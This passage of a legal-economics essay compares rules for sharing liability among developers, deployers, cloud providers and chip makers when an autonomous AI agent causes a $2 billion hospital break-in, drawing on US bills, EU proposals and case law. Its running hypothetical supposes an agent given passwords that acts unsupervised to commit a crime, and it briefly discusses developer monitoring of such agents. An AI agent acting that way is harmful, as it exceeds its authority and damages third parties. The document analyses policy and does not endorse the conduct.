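Other economic work also divides liability or adjusts it to the parties' roles. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, look for the best way to share it between a manufacturer and a human user. *Liability for Robots* combines negligence with strict liability so that robot operators still have a reason to be careful. Buiten (2024), in *Product liability for defective AI*, would define a defect according to how much control each party has and how much it knows about the risk. Together these papers give good support for making developers of highly autonomous systems bear most of the liability, but little for making them bear all of it.

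### A worthwhile precaution that C skips

An example with only A and C shows what exclusive liability can cost. Assume the agent has a 3 per cent chance each year of causing the $2 billion loss, so the expected damage is $60 million a year. A can cut the chance to 2 per cent by spending $10 million a year on better training and testing. C can cut it by one more percentage point by spending $4 million a year on restricting the agent's passwords and paying someone to watch it overnight. Each percentage point cut reduces the expected damage by $20 million a year.

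| Who takes care | Yearly chance | Expected damage | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3% | $60 million | $0 | $60 million |
| A only | 2% | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| A and C | 1% | $20 million | $14 million | $34 million |

If A alone is liable, it will spend its $10 million on precaution, because doing so saves it $20 million in expected damages. C isn't liable, so it won't spend the $4 million that would prevent another $20 million of expected damage. The total cost is then $50 million a year, $16 million more than the $34 million it would be if C also took its precaution.

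C is also the cheaper avoider here, since it gets the same reduction in risk for less than half the price. But if the law made only C liable, perhaps nobody would pay for A's precaution, which is also worth having. The term "least-cost avoider" is a poor guide when both parties can take useful precautions, because it suggests that only one of them should.

The loss is larger if the two precautions work only in combination. Suppose the chance stays at 3 per cent unless both firms act, and then falls to 1 per cent. A knows that C will do nothing, so A does nothing either, because its $10 million would be wasted. The total cost is $60 million, which is $26 million more than necessary.

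Real deployers have other reasons to be careful, such as protecting their reputation and their own computers. Those reasons might be enough to make C spend the $4 million, but the liability rule would not be the cause.

### When a contract can make C act

A saves the $20 million if C takes the precaution, so A could refuse to supply C unless C restricts the passwords and supervises the agent, or it could offer C a discount for doing so. Any discount between $4 million and $20 million leaves both firms better off. If they agree on one, C takes the precaution and exclusive liability wastes nothing. Whether they can agree depends on several practical matters.

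A needs a way to bind C to its terms. In the running example A deals with B, and C buys its model from B, so A would have to make B pass the terms on. A also needs to check that C keeps its promise. Software can enforce a limit on passwords, but A would find it harder to tell from outside whether someone is supervising an agent overnight. Checking is worthwhile if it costs A less than the $16 million at stake. For a developer with thousands of small customers, each adding only a little risk, checking may cost more than it saves.

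A must also stand to lose enough money. Cutting the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $4 million only to a firm that expects to lose at least $400 million in one. If A's assets would run out at $300 million, C's precaution is worth only $3 million to A, and A will not pay $4 million for it. Insurance can have the same effect. Once an insurer has taken over the loss, A benefits from C's care only if the insurer charges less when A's customers are careful. So for Trout's scheme to work well, the insurer would have to assess deployers as well as developers.

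A could instead let C choose its own precautions and require it to repay part of any damages. That works only if C is rich enough. If C has $100 million, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth only $1 million to it, so it will not spend $4 million on the precaution. Repayment also weakens A's own incentive to take care, which Buiten and colleagues describe as a free-riding problem. In the example, C must bear at least 20 per cent of the loss before it acts, and A stops acting if C bears more than half. If A bore 70 per cent and C bore 30 per cent, both would take care, but only if each could pay its share. A contract term requiring the precaution itself is safer when A can easily check that C has complied.

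### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in the United States Senate would make developers the primary defendants, but not the only possible ones. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) in September 2025. It would create a federal claim against a developer that designed its system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise about the product. A developer would also be strictly liable if its system was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

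A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise it could ask to leave the case, and Section 302 says the court "shall dismiss" it if three things are true:

- The developer is a party to the case and within the court's jurisdiction.

- The developer is solvent and able to pay any likely judgment.

- The deployer has not made itself liable through modification or misuse.

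Under the AI LEAD Act, if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. These rules address two of the conditions on which nuclear channeling depends, that the liable party can pay and that courts can reach it. Nuclear law tries to guarantee both in advance through licences and compulsory insurance, whereas the Act would have a judge check them after the accident and allow the deployer to be held liable if either is not met. Having a second defendant helps when a foreign developer ignores the court. It helps less when the loss is too large for the developer to pay, since the deployer is probably smaller.

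In the hospital case, C's liability under the bill would depend largely on whether it misused the model. If A sold the model for building agents, giving an agent passwords was probably an intended use, and leaving it unsupervised might be careless but not intentional misuse. C could then get the federal claim against it dismissed, even though its $4 million precaution would have been worth taking. The hospital might still sue C for negligence under state law, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. If A and C were both liable under the bill, the hospital could sue both, each for the part of the harm that its conduct caused.

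The bill also would not prevent A from writing safety requirements into its contracts. Section 201 would strike out terms that unreasonably limit liability, which might affect a promise by C to repay A's damages. It should not strike out a duty to supervise the agent, because that duty would not limit anyone's liability.

The bill has no cap and no compulsory insurance, and most of its claims require proof of carelessness or of a defect. It therefore copies only one feature of channeling, the early exit for other defendants. The bill went to committee on the day the senators introduced it, and BillTrack50's legislation-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act* (2025), lists no later step. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included similar rules in a draft of nearly 300 pages that she released in March 2026. Stone (2026) reports in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability,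 Section 230* that the draft, like the bill, would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. Whether B's fine-tuning would count as a substantial modification is a separate problem, which legislators in Rhode Island have also taken up.

### Illinois and a shield with no payer behind it

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed a very different bill in Illinois in February 2026. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have excused developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. The harm also had to involve either someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way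 that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing.

To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on its risk assessments. A developer could meet the publication requirements in other ways, such as by accepting the safety rules adopted under the European Union's AI Act or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

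The hospital break-in fits this definition well, assuming at least $1 billion of the loss was property damage. An agent acting alone did something that would be a crime if a human did it. If A had published its documents and had not been reckless, the hospital could recover nothing from A, even if A had been negligent.

The hospital would still have claims against B and C, but the bill did not make those claims easier to win or require either firm to carry insurance. In the earlier example, A was 50 per cent responsible, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. Where each defendant owes only its own share, the hospital would collect $1.45 billion without the bill, made up of $1 billion from A, $400 million from C and the $50 million that B has. The bill would remove A's $1 billion, leaving the hospital with $450 million.

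The Illinois bill provided immunity, which differs from channeling in what matters most to victims, whether they have someone else to claim against. Nuclear law bars claims against the valve maker but gives victims a strict liability claim against an insured operator in exchange. The Illinois bill removed a defendant without providing another.

Because the shield covered only critical harms, A could, oddly, be liable for carelessly causing $900 million of damage but not for carelessly causing $2 billion. Trout's proposal instead makes the developer's liability stricter for the largest accidents.

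PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI supported the bill and calls this a shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, opposed the bill, which never left committee. Senators extended its deadline three times, and the official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that it went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May.

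Illinois instead passed SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first American state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so it would give the hospital no new claim against anyone.

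A federal bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would give developers much narrower protection from liability. The news site PYMNTS reports that the bill would protect developers only when licensed professionals such as doctors or engineers use their products, and only if the developers publish a model card and key design specifications. A victim could then at least identify a qualified person who chose to rely on the AI.

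### The House draft of October 2026

On 7 October 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, presented draft legislation called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it is meant to clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their agents, and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, also says it targets developers.

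The hospital is a third party because it never bought anything from A and has no contract with it, so the draft would strengthen the hospital's claim against A. To channel liability to A, a law would also have to bar the claims against B and C or make A's insurance pay them.

Politicians disagree about whether to go that far. Around the end of September, several senators from both parties called for both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to cause conflicts over who pays. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills that cover company liability,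 according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They will have to decide whether C should be a defendant too.

### What a developer can see and stop

Developers can object that they neither see nor control most of what people do with their models. Developer A trained a general-purpose model that can draft letters, write software or search a network for weaknesses, but it did not choose the hospital or give the agent any passwords. A nuclear operator, by contrast, knows what its reactor is for and who is in the control room. If A cannot tell careful customers from careless ones, it cannot charge the careless ones more, and the careful customers pay for the others' accidents.

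This objection is much weaker when A hosts the model. C's agent consists of a program that runs on D's computers and a model that decides what the program should do next. If the model runs on A's computers, the program has to send A a request each time it needs a decision. A can keep a record of those requests, scan them for signs of a break-in and close the account. It can do the same if B fine-tuned the model through A's service and the new version stayed on A's computers. In both cases A looks more like a nuclear operator than a reactor builder, because it still runs the model and can switch it off.

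Strict liability would give A a reason to use that power. If monitoring stopped a third of the break-ins, it would cut the yearly chance from 3 per cent to 2 and save A $20 million in expected damages. The Illinois bill seems to reflect the difference that hosting makes. Section 15 called for a plan to monitor for critical harm and respond to it only "to the extent that the frontier model is deployed by the developer". But the bill required a developer to follow its protocol only before release, so a developer that neglected monitoring afterwards might have kept its shield.

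Monitoring has limits even when the model runs on A's own computers. Companies pay security experts to break into their networks to find weak points, and the requests from such a test can look the same as those from a crime. C can tell A that the hospital agreed to a test, and A may have no quick way to check. A fast agent could also do most of the damage before anyone at A notices. And if A has released the model for download, A has no requests to scan and no account to close.

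But C knows which passwords it gave the agent, whether the hospital agreed to anything and whether anyone was on duty that night. Unlike Trout, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini would hold the deployer liable.

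## The case for making the deployer liable

European proposals on AI liability mostly start from the "operator", roughly whoever runs an AI system and profits from it. In the running example, that is usually C, the deployer. Bertolini, an associate professor of private law, would have C pay the hospital first and then recover what it can from A and B. His proposal is meant to address cases where several companies qualify as operators, which two earlier European documents handled differently.

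### Control and benefit

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the European Commission's independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, recommends strict liability for technologies that may typically cause significant harm in non-private places, such as robots in public spaces. Under its proposal, the operator would be liable, meaning the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it.

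Two companies can meet that test at once. The panel called one the front-end operator, which mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. It called the other the back-end operator, which continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential, ongoing support. When both exist, strict liability should lie with the one that has more control over the risks.

C is the front-end operator in the hospital case because it decided what the agent would do. A is a back-end operator if it hosts the model and keeps updating it. It is hard to say which has more control. Only C could have withheld the passwords, but A could have changed the model or closed the account. A judge would have to weigh these powers after the accident, and a cautious hospital would sue both companies. The panel's rule makes one operator strictly liable, but the parties may not learn which one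 until the lawsuit ends, whereas a nuclear operator is named on a licence before any accident.

The panel would also still allow other claims, including claims against the producer of a defective product. It added a rule for firms that cooperate in supplying parts of one "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but cannot show which one, all the firms should be jointly and severally liable. C's agent cannot work without a model, which suggests that the agent and A's model form a single unit. But A and C probably don't market the agent together, and A's model is presumably used in thousands of other products, so a court could decide either way.

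### Parliament makes every operator liable

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation and attached a draft. The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) uses the panel's two kinds of operator and compares an operator to the owner of a car. But it drops the search for the one with more control. If a system has several operators, Article 11 makes them all jointly and severally liable. (A back-end operator that counts as a producer under product liability law would answer under that law instead.)

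Liability would be strict for high-risk systems on an official list, and the only general excuse would be force majeure, an extraordinary event outside the operator's control. Both kinds of operator would have to carry insurance. An operator could seek recourse only after the victim had received full compensation. The operators' shares would depend on how much control each had, and if one could not pay, the others would cover the shortfall.

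If A, B and C were all operators with the same 50, 30 and 20 per cent shares, A and C would have to cover the $550 million that B cannot pay. If they split it in proportion to their shares, A would pay an extra $393 million and C an extra $157 million.

That calculation leaves out the draft's caps, which are tiny compared with the losses in a catastrophe. Article 5 limits compensation to €1 million for property damage and economic loss, and to €2 million for death and injury. Each limit covers all the harm of that kind from a single operation of a system. The hospital would receive less than 0.1 per cent of its $2 billion. If the break-in also injured 100 patients, they would share €2 million, or €20,000 each.

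The drafters evidently had smaller accidents in mind. They justified the low ceiling by saying that it concerned harm to a single person. They encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds for events that cause collective damage far above the caps. The resolution opposes using a publicly financed EU fund to fill gaps in insurance.

### Why Bertolini wants one payer

The Parliament's legal affairs committee later commissioned a study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*. In it, Bertolini (2025) supports strict liability and the test of control and benefit, but he thinks the Parliament was wrong to allow several operators. With an automated car, the manufacturer, the mechanic, the network provider and the company running a smart road might all qualify.

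Bertolini's main objection is that joint and several liability does not help when nobody knows what caused the accident. In a standard legal example, two hunters fire at the same moment and one bullet hits a third hunter. Nobody can tell whose bullet it was, but both men did the same dangerous thing, so making both liable seems fair. Bertolini thinks AI accidents are usually different. He imagines a man with a bionic arm who drives off the road and dies. The man may have steered badly, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced it carelessly. Some of these causes could have combined, while others would rule each other out, so even the type of cause is unknown, unlike in the hunters' case.

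Joint and several liability applies only once several parties have each been found liable. If C's passwords were the only cause of the hospital break-in, A was not responsible for any of it, and a claim against A should fail. To be safe, the hospital would have to sue every possible operator and argue about causation with each.

This is a good objection to ordinary tort law, but it may not apply to the Parliament's draft. Article 4 makes an operator liable for any harm that its high-risk system causes. On a plain reading, the hospital would need to show only that the agent caused the damage and that A, B and C were its operators. Bertolini reads the draft more narrowly. It defines an operator as someone who controls "a risk", which he takes to mean that each operator is liable only for the risk it controls. He accepts that joint and several liability would work if being an operator were enough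 to make someone liable.

Bertolini would still object to the cost of insurance. If A, B and C could each owe the whole $2 billion, each would want $2 billion of cover, even for accidents its own part of the system did not cause. Nuclear insurers avoid this stacking, which would tie up $6 billion for a $2 billion loss. The hospital can collect only once, so the expected claims would not triple, but the capital behind the policies would, and insurers charge for that capital. He expects the extra cost to discourage useful activity. As with Trout's insurance argument, a shared policy would also solve the problem, so the objection doesn't settle who should be the defendant.

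He would make a single party pay, the one best placed to reduce the risk and to manage the cost of any harm that still occurs. He identifies this as the last party in contact with the victim among those that controlled the system and used it to provide a product or service. European consumer law has a similar rule for shops. A customer with a faulty washing machine can generally claim from the shop, even if the fault arose in the factory, and the shop can then pursue the manufacturer.

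The hospital is not C's customer and never agreed to deal with its agent, but Bertolini's test also considers who was using the system professionally when the damage occurred, and that was C. The hospital would still have to find out whose agent it was, perhaps by tracing the intrusion to D's computers and learning who had rented them.

Bertolini cares more about compensating victims than about deterring accidents. He says there is no evidence that product liability has made companies invest more in safety, and he trusts safety regulation and companies' fear of a bad reputation to do so instead. He fundamentally disagrees with Trout, who wants liability and insurance to make developers more careful. Someone who shares Bertolini's doubts will care less about whether C is the least-cost avoider and more about whether the hospital is compensated quickly.

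He also rejects liability caps, because no single cap could suit every kind of AI. A cap of two million euros may be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a crash with several victims or a faulty trading system.

### Provider, deployer or both

Bertolini would accept a law that made both the provider and the deployer liable, and in one passage he prefers it. He takes both terms from the EU's AI Act. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. He thinks the facts of each accident would show which of them was liable, so the victim would still face one defendant.

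The hospital case is less clear-cut. A is a provider because it offers a model. C is a provider because it sells an agent, and also a deployer because it was running the agent. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Privacy, reads the proposal as making providers, deployers or both liable, depending on their degree of involvement. If courts had to measure involvement, they would face the dispute that Bertolini wants to avoid. He also suggests adding joint and several liability to further protect victims, although he explains a few pages earlier why it fails.

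Still, naming both the provider and the deployer closes one gap. If a hobbyist had been running the agent at home, the AI Act would not count him as a deployer. The hospital would then have nobody to claim against under a rule that named only deployers, but it could claim against the provider under a rule that named both.

### Paying first is different from paying alone

For a victim, Bertolini's operator would be much like a nuclear operator. Both are strictly liable, and the victim doesn't have to find out which company in the chain made the mistake. The two differ in what happens after the operator pays the victim.

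A nuclear operator usually has to absorb the loss because its rights of recourse are narrow. Bertolini, by contrast, wants the law to give his operator an express right of recourse against other companies in the chain. C would pay first and might then recover most of the money from A. He also wants the new claim to be attractive enough that victims choose it over their other remedies. This assumes those remedies still exist, whereas nuclear law abolishes them.

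Recourse partly answers the objection that making one party exclusively liable gives everyone else less reason to take care. If the deployer can recover the developer's share of the damages, the developer has a reason to test its model. The deployer still has a reason to supervise its agent because it must pay its own share.

Suppose C is a large company with $5 billion in assets. It pays the hospital $2 billion and then sues A and B. If the court again divides responsibility 50, 30 and 20 percent, A owes C $1 billion and B owes it $600 million. B has only $50 million, so C recovers $1.05 billion and bears the remaining $950 million. That is its own $400 million share plus the $550 million that B cannot pay. Because C pays first, it carries the risk that its suppliers cannot pay. The Parliament's draft would make A bear part of the $550 million shortfall if A were also a liable operator.

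C may not recover even that much. Strict liability helps the hospital recover from C, but it does not automatically help C recover from A. Bertolini expects C to use product liability, contract law or negotiation. C might therefore have to prove that the model was defective while A holds the test results. His prediction that the scheme would make lawsuits almost entirely unnecessary seems too optimistic for a dispute over $1 billion. The scheme moves the argument to a later lawsuit between companies, but the hospital still benefits because it has already been paid.

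A contract can also limit or exclude C's right of recourse. Suppose C had to accept terms limiting A's liability to $5 million in order to use the model. C then recovers $5 million from A and $50 million from B, and bears the remaining $1.945 billion itself. A was responsible for half the damage but pays only 0.25 per cent of the total. Nuclear law normally protects a supplier from recourse unless it has accepted recourse by contract, whereas here A is exposed to recourse unless a contract limits or excludes it. A large developer with many small customers could probably insist on such a term.

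The Parliament noticed the problem in 2020. Its draft would cancel agreements between an operator and a victim that limited the victim's rights, but would not affect a contract between A and C. For contracts between businesses, the resolution only asked the Commission to consider whether new rules against non-liability clauses were necessary. The AI LEAD Act in the United States goes further and would strike out terms that unreasonably limit liability. A first-payer law for AI would need a similar rule, or developers could use contracts to make deployers exclusively liable.

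### A deployer with $50 million

All of this assumes that C can pay the hospital. If C has only $50 million, the hospital receives at most 2.5 per cent of its loss under the single-payer rule. Recourse would not help, because C would have paid less than its own $400 million share and would normally have nothing to recover from A. The Parliament's draft would also block the recourse claim, because the hospital would not have received full compensation.

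The table compares the possible rules, assuming that B and C have $50 million each, A can pay whatever it owes, and the caps do not apply.

| Rule | Hospital receives | A pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm owes only its own share | $1.1 billion | $1 billion |
| Joint and several liability | $2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| C alone owes the hospital, without insurance | $50 million | Nothing |
| C alone owes the hospital, with $2 billion of insurance | $2 billion | Up to $1 billion, if the insurer wins recourse |

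Joint and several liability works well here because it lets the hospital reach a defendant with money, an advantage to which Bertolini gives little weight. If C were the single payer and went bankrupt, the hospital could still try to sue A under ordinary law, but it would face all the difficulties of proof that having a single payer was supposed to remove.

C is also judgment-proof, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $2 billion accident than a $50 million one. Bertolini relies on regulation, which reduces this problem but does not solve it, because a regulator must then supervise every small company that runs a powerful agent.

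Bertolini's rule covers high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them, and that definition depends largely on a system's use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. C's general-purpose agent might not qualify, however capable the model inside it was. The Act also lets a provider document why it considers its system not to be high-risk. Bertolini criticises this uncertainty and wants a procedure to certify in advance whether a system is high-risk. He would not create a weaker liability rule for other systems, so if the agent fell outside the category, the hospital would have to rely on national law.

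His reasons for a single payer also suit modest losses better than large ones. He worries about victims for whom a lawsuit would cost too much compared with the damages at stake. A hospital that has lost $2 billion can afford lawyers to sue A, B and C. It is more likely to have trouble collecting the full damages.

### Insurance and combined claims

Compulsory insurance is the obvious reply. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought it more suitable when the possible harm was more severe and the operator was less likely to be able to pay, and both are true of C. If C had a $2 billion policy, its small size would not matter to the hospital.

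An insurer would also be a much stronger claimant than C. Under Article 12 of the Parliament's draft, an insurer that pays the victim takes over the victim's claims against anyone else for the same damage. The hospital never signed A's terms, so the $5 million limit in C's contract should not bind the insurer. The insurer would still have to prove its case against A. A might also require C to buy a policy in which the insurer gives up such claims, which companies often require in commercial contracts.

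Bertolini adds that an operator can combine many claims into one. Suppose a flaw in A's model causes 200 break-ins at small clinics, each costing $10 million. No clinic may want to fight A alone, but C's insurer could pay all 200 and sue once for A's share of the $2 billion, using the pattern of identical failures as evidence. This would work well for repeated accidents but would not help much with a single disaster, where there is only one claim and no pattern.

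The difficulty is getting the insurance. At the 3 per cent yearly chance of an accident assumed earlier, a fair premium for $2 billion of cover would be at least $60 million a year, more than C owns. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the premium would be about $200,000. Insurers need data on past claims to judge which figure is closer, and the Parliament's draft acknowledges that those data are missing. The draft's insurance requirement looked affordable because of the caps of €1 million and €2 million. Bertolini proposes having no caps, but a legislator would still have to choose how much insurance to require, and the hospital would depend on C's assets for any loss above that amount.

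Insuring every deployer separately also brings back the stacking problem. If 50 companies run agents on A's model and each has a $2 billion policy, one flaw in the model could trigger all 50 policies and cost insurers $100 billion. A single policy for A could set one limit for the whole event. The Parliament's draft suggests exploring insurance attached to the product instead of the responsible person, which might allow A and its deployers to share cover. But that scheme would look more like American economic channeling than like Bertolini's single payer.

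Deployer liability works best for losses that an ordinary business can insure. Victims can sue a nearby company, and the companies involved can then argue over who bears the loss. For a $2 billion loss, small deployers would need a richer party, most obviously the developer, to cover what they couldn't pay.

### The withdrawn directive and the 2026 campaign

The Commission never proposed the operator regulation that Parliament had requested. In September 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have kept liability based on fault but made claims easier to bring. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal, courts could have presumed a causal link unless the defendant disproved it, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

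The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that this followed an AI summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation, though the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the Commission did not foresee an agreement and said it would consider a new proposal or another approach.

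Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Bertolini agreed about the directive and thought passing it unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it, because a weak law would block a better one. But he also warned that withdrawing it without a replacement would leave each country to write its own rules, citing Germany's law on automated driving as an early example. Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) confirms that national law still governs most AI liability, alongside a new Product Liability Directive that member states must adopt by December 2026.

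Four senior members of the Parliament tried to reopen the question in September 2026, after a series of cyberattacks involving AI, by asking the Commission for an AI Liability Act, according to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*, a Vietnamese news report. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, one of the four, Brando Benifei, discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies.

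The Commission did not agree to the request. It defended the withdrawal when the Parliament debated AI on 22 October, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that governments and legislators had failed to agree on the old proposal, according to *В Европарламенте поссорились из-за правил ответственности для создателей ИИ* (72news.ru, 2026), a Russian site's article relaying a Politico report. Centre-left and Green members wanted a new law, while centre-right members wanted less bureaucracy and more investment. Legislators were still split on 26 October, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), so neither institution had revived the directive by then.

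Even if the campaign succeeds, it may not produce the law that Bertolini proposed. The four members want the companies that develop the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to be liable for damage their technology causes, including damage nobody foresaw. One of the four, the German member Axel Voss, was behind the Parliament's 2020 resolution, which focused instead on whoever operated an AI system.

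## Whether cloud and chip suppliers should be shielded

Firm D rented out the computing and firm E made the chips, and neither had much to do with what the agent did. But they may be the richest of the five firms, which would give the hospital a reason to sue them if A, B and C cannot pay its $2 billion. Whether D and E need a shield depends partly on how exposed they already are to liability, and in the United States they are not very exposed.

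### Selling a sound part

American product liability law protects a company whose non-defective part ends up in somebody else's dangerous product. Drowota (2001) set out the rule for the Tennessee Supreme Court in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, a case about an injury at a microwave oven factory. Komatsu had supplied six metal presses for one production line. Each had an infrared beam across its front that stopped the line if anything interrupted it. But the layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so that beam had to stay off. A worker, McArthur Davis, reached into the press to remove a scrap of metal, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand.

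Under the rule, a parts supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in fitting the part into the design of the finished product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm. Without these limits, suppliers would have to hire experts to check machines they had no role in designing. California has essentially the same rule, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a standard jury instruction.

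E is therefore not liable if its chips worked properly. Knowing that customers were running agents on them would probably not change this. In an older case that Drowota discusses, a furnace maker knew how its customer planned to install the furnace but was not liable when a worker fell into the open pit around it. Technical advice alone does not make a supplier a participant, so E's engineers could help D get more speed out of the chips.

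D's position is less clear. Renting out computers looks more like a service than a product, so the hospital might have to prove negligence instead. D could be liable if its own service had failed, for example if a flaw in the barriers between customers had let the agent read another customer's passwords. It could also be liable if its staff had helped C design the agent.

### Helping someone else do wrong

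The hospital could also accuse D of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping another party commit a wrong. The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that they had knowingly let ISIS use their platforms to recruit and raise money. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong itself, and that the family had identified no duty for the companies to cut off customers after discovering their misconduct.

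The case concerned an antiterrorism statute, but the justices relied on general tort principles. D rents computers to almost anyone, much as the platforms let almost anyone post, and nobody in the running example meant to break into the hospital. But the law firm Jones Day's summary, *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023), notes a possible exception for a firm that provides routine services "in an unusual way" or sells especially "dangerous wares" to a terrorist group. That description seems a poor fit for ordinary computing but would better fit a model unusually good at breaking into networks.

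The Supreme Court ruled similarly on copyright in March 2026, when it reversed a billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) reports that a provider is not liable just because it knows its customers infringe. It must have encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* points out that internet access has substantial lawful uses. Rented computing does too. The decision covers only copyright, but it is a helpful comparison for D.

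Contracts give cloud providers only limited protection. They commonly limit what the provider owes its customer and require the customer to reimburse the provider for claims by outsiders. The limit binds C but not the hospital, which never signed the contract. C's promise to reimburse D is worth at most $50 million if that is all C has.

### When a cloud company gets closer

A Florida lawsuit shows how a supplier can lose some of this protection. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot and killed himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let her proceed against Google as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting.

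Garcia alleged that former Google engineers founded Character Technologies, that Google contributed AI technology to the app, and that the underlying model began at Google. Google also supplied computing, including its own AI chips (TPUs), in exchange for a note convertible into shares. The judge thought this could amount to substantial participation in the design. She wrote that it would not have been enough if the start-up had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

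The aiding-and-abetting claim required actual knowledge, and recklessness in not knowing would not be enough. To show that Google had this knowledge, Garcia relied on research by Google employees into the dangers of its earlier model, LaMDA. The judge also distinguished Google's computing services from Twitter's platform, because Google offered them only to sophisticated customers and adapted them to this customer's needs.

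The cloud contract therefore helped both claims, although neither depended on it alone. A company that only rented out machines would have contributed no model and had no internal reports on the model's faults. At this stage of the case, the judge also had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true. Google denied making any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial tested the allegations.

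Goldman thought in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the claims against Google might look quite different once Google could present evidence. Google might show, for instance, that someone had already dealt with the problems its employees had raised. D would face a real risk of a similar claim if it had invested in C, built a special computing cluster for C's agent and known that the agent was unsafe. If D had only rented C some machines on its usual terms, the hospital would probably lose its claim against D.

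### One policy for all five firms

If legislators wanted to protect suppliers through economic channeling, they would require A to buy a $500 million insurance policy that paid any judgment arising from A's model, whichever firm the hospital sued. This arrangement copies American nuclear insurance.

The policy would cover only a quarter of the hospital's loss. Assume A has another $400 million, B and C have $50 million each, and D can pay any amount. D ignored clear reports that the agent was attacking other networks, so a court finds D 5 per cent responsible. The court finds A, B and C responsible for the other 95 per cent, and E for nothing. It holds A, B, C and D jointly and severally liable.

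The insurer pays the first $500 million. If the law does not cap liability, the hospital can collect the remaining $1.5 billion from D, which can then recover at most $500 million from the other three. D ends up paying $1 billion, which is a third less than it would pay without the policy but still ten times its own $100 million share, so the policy hardly shields it.

| Rule | Hospital receives | D pays in the end |
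|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law, no shared policy | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
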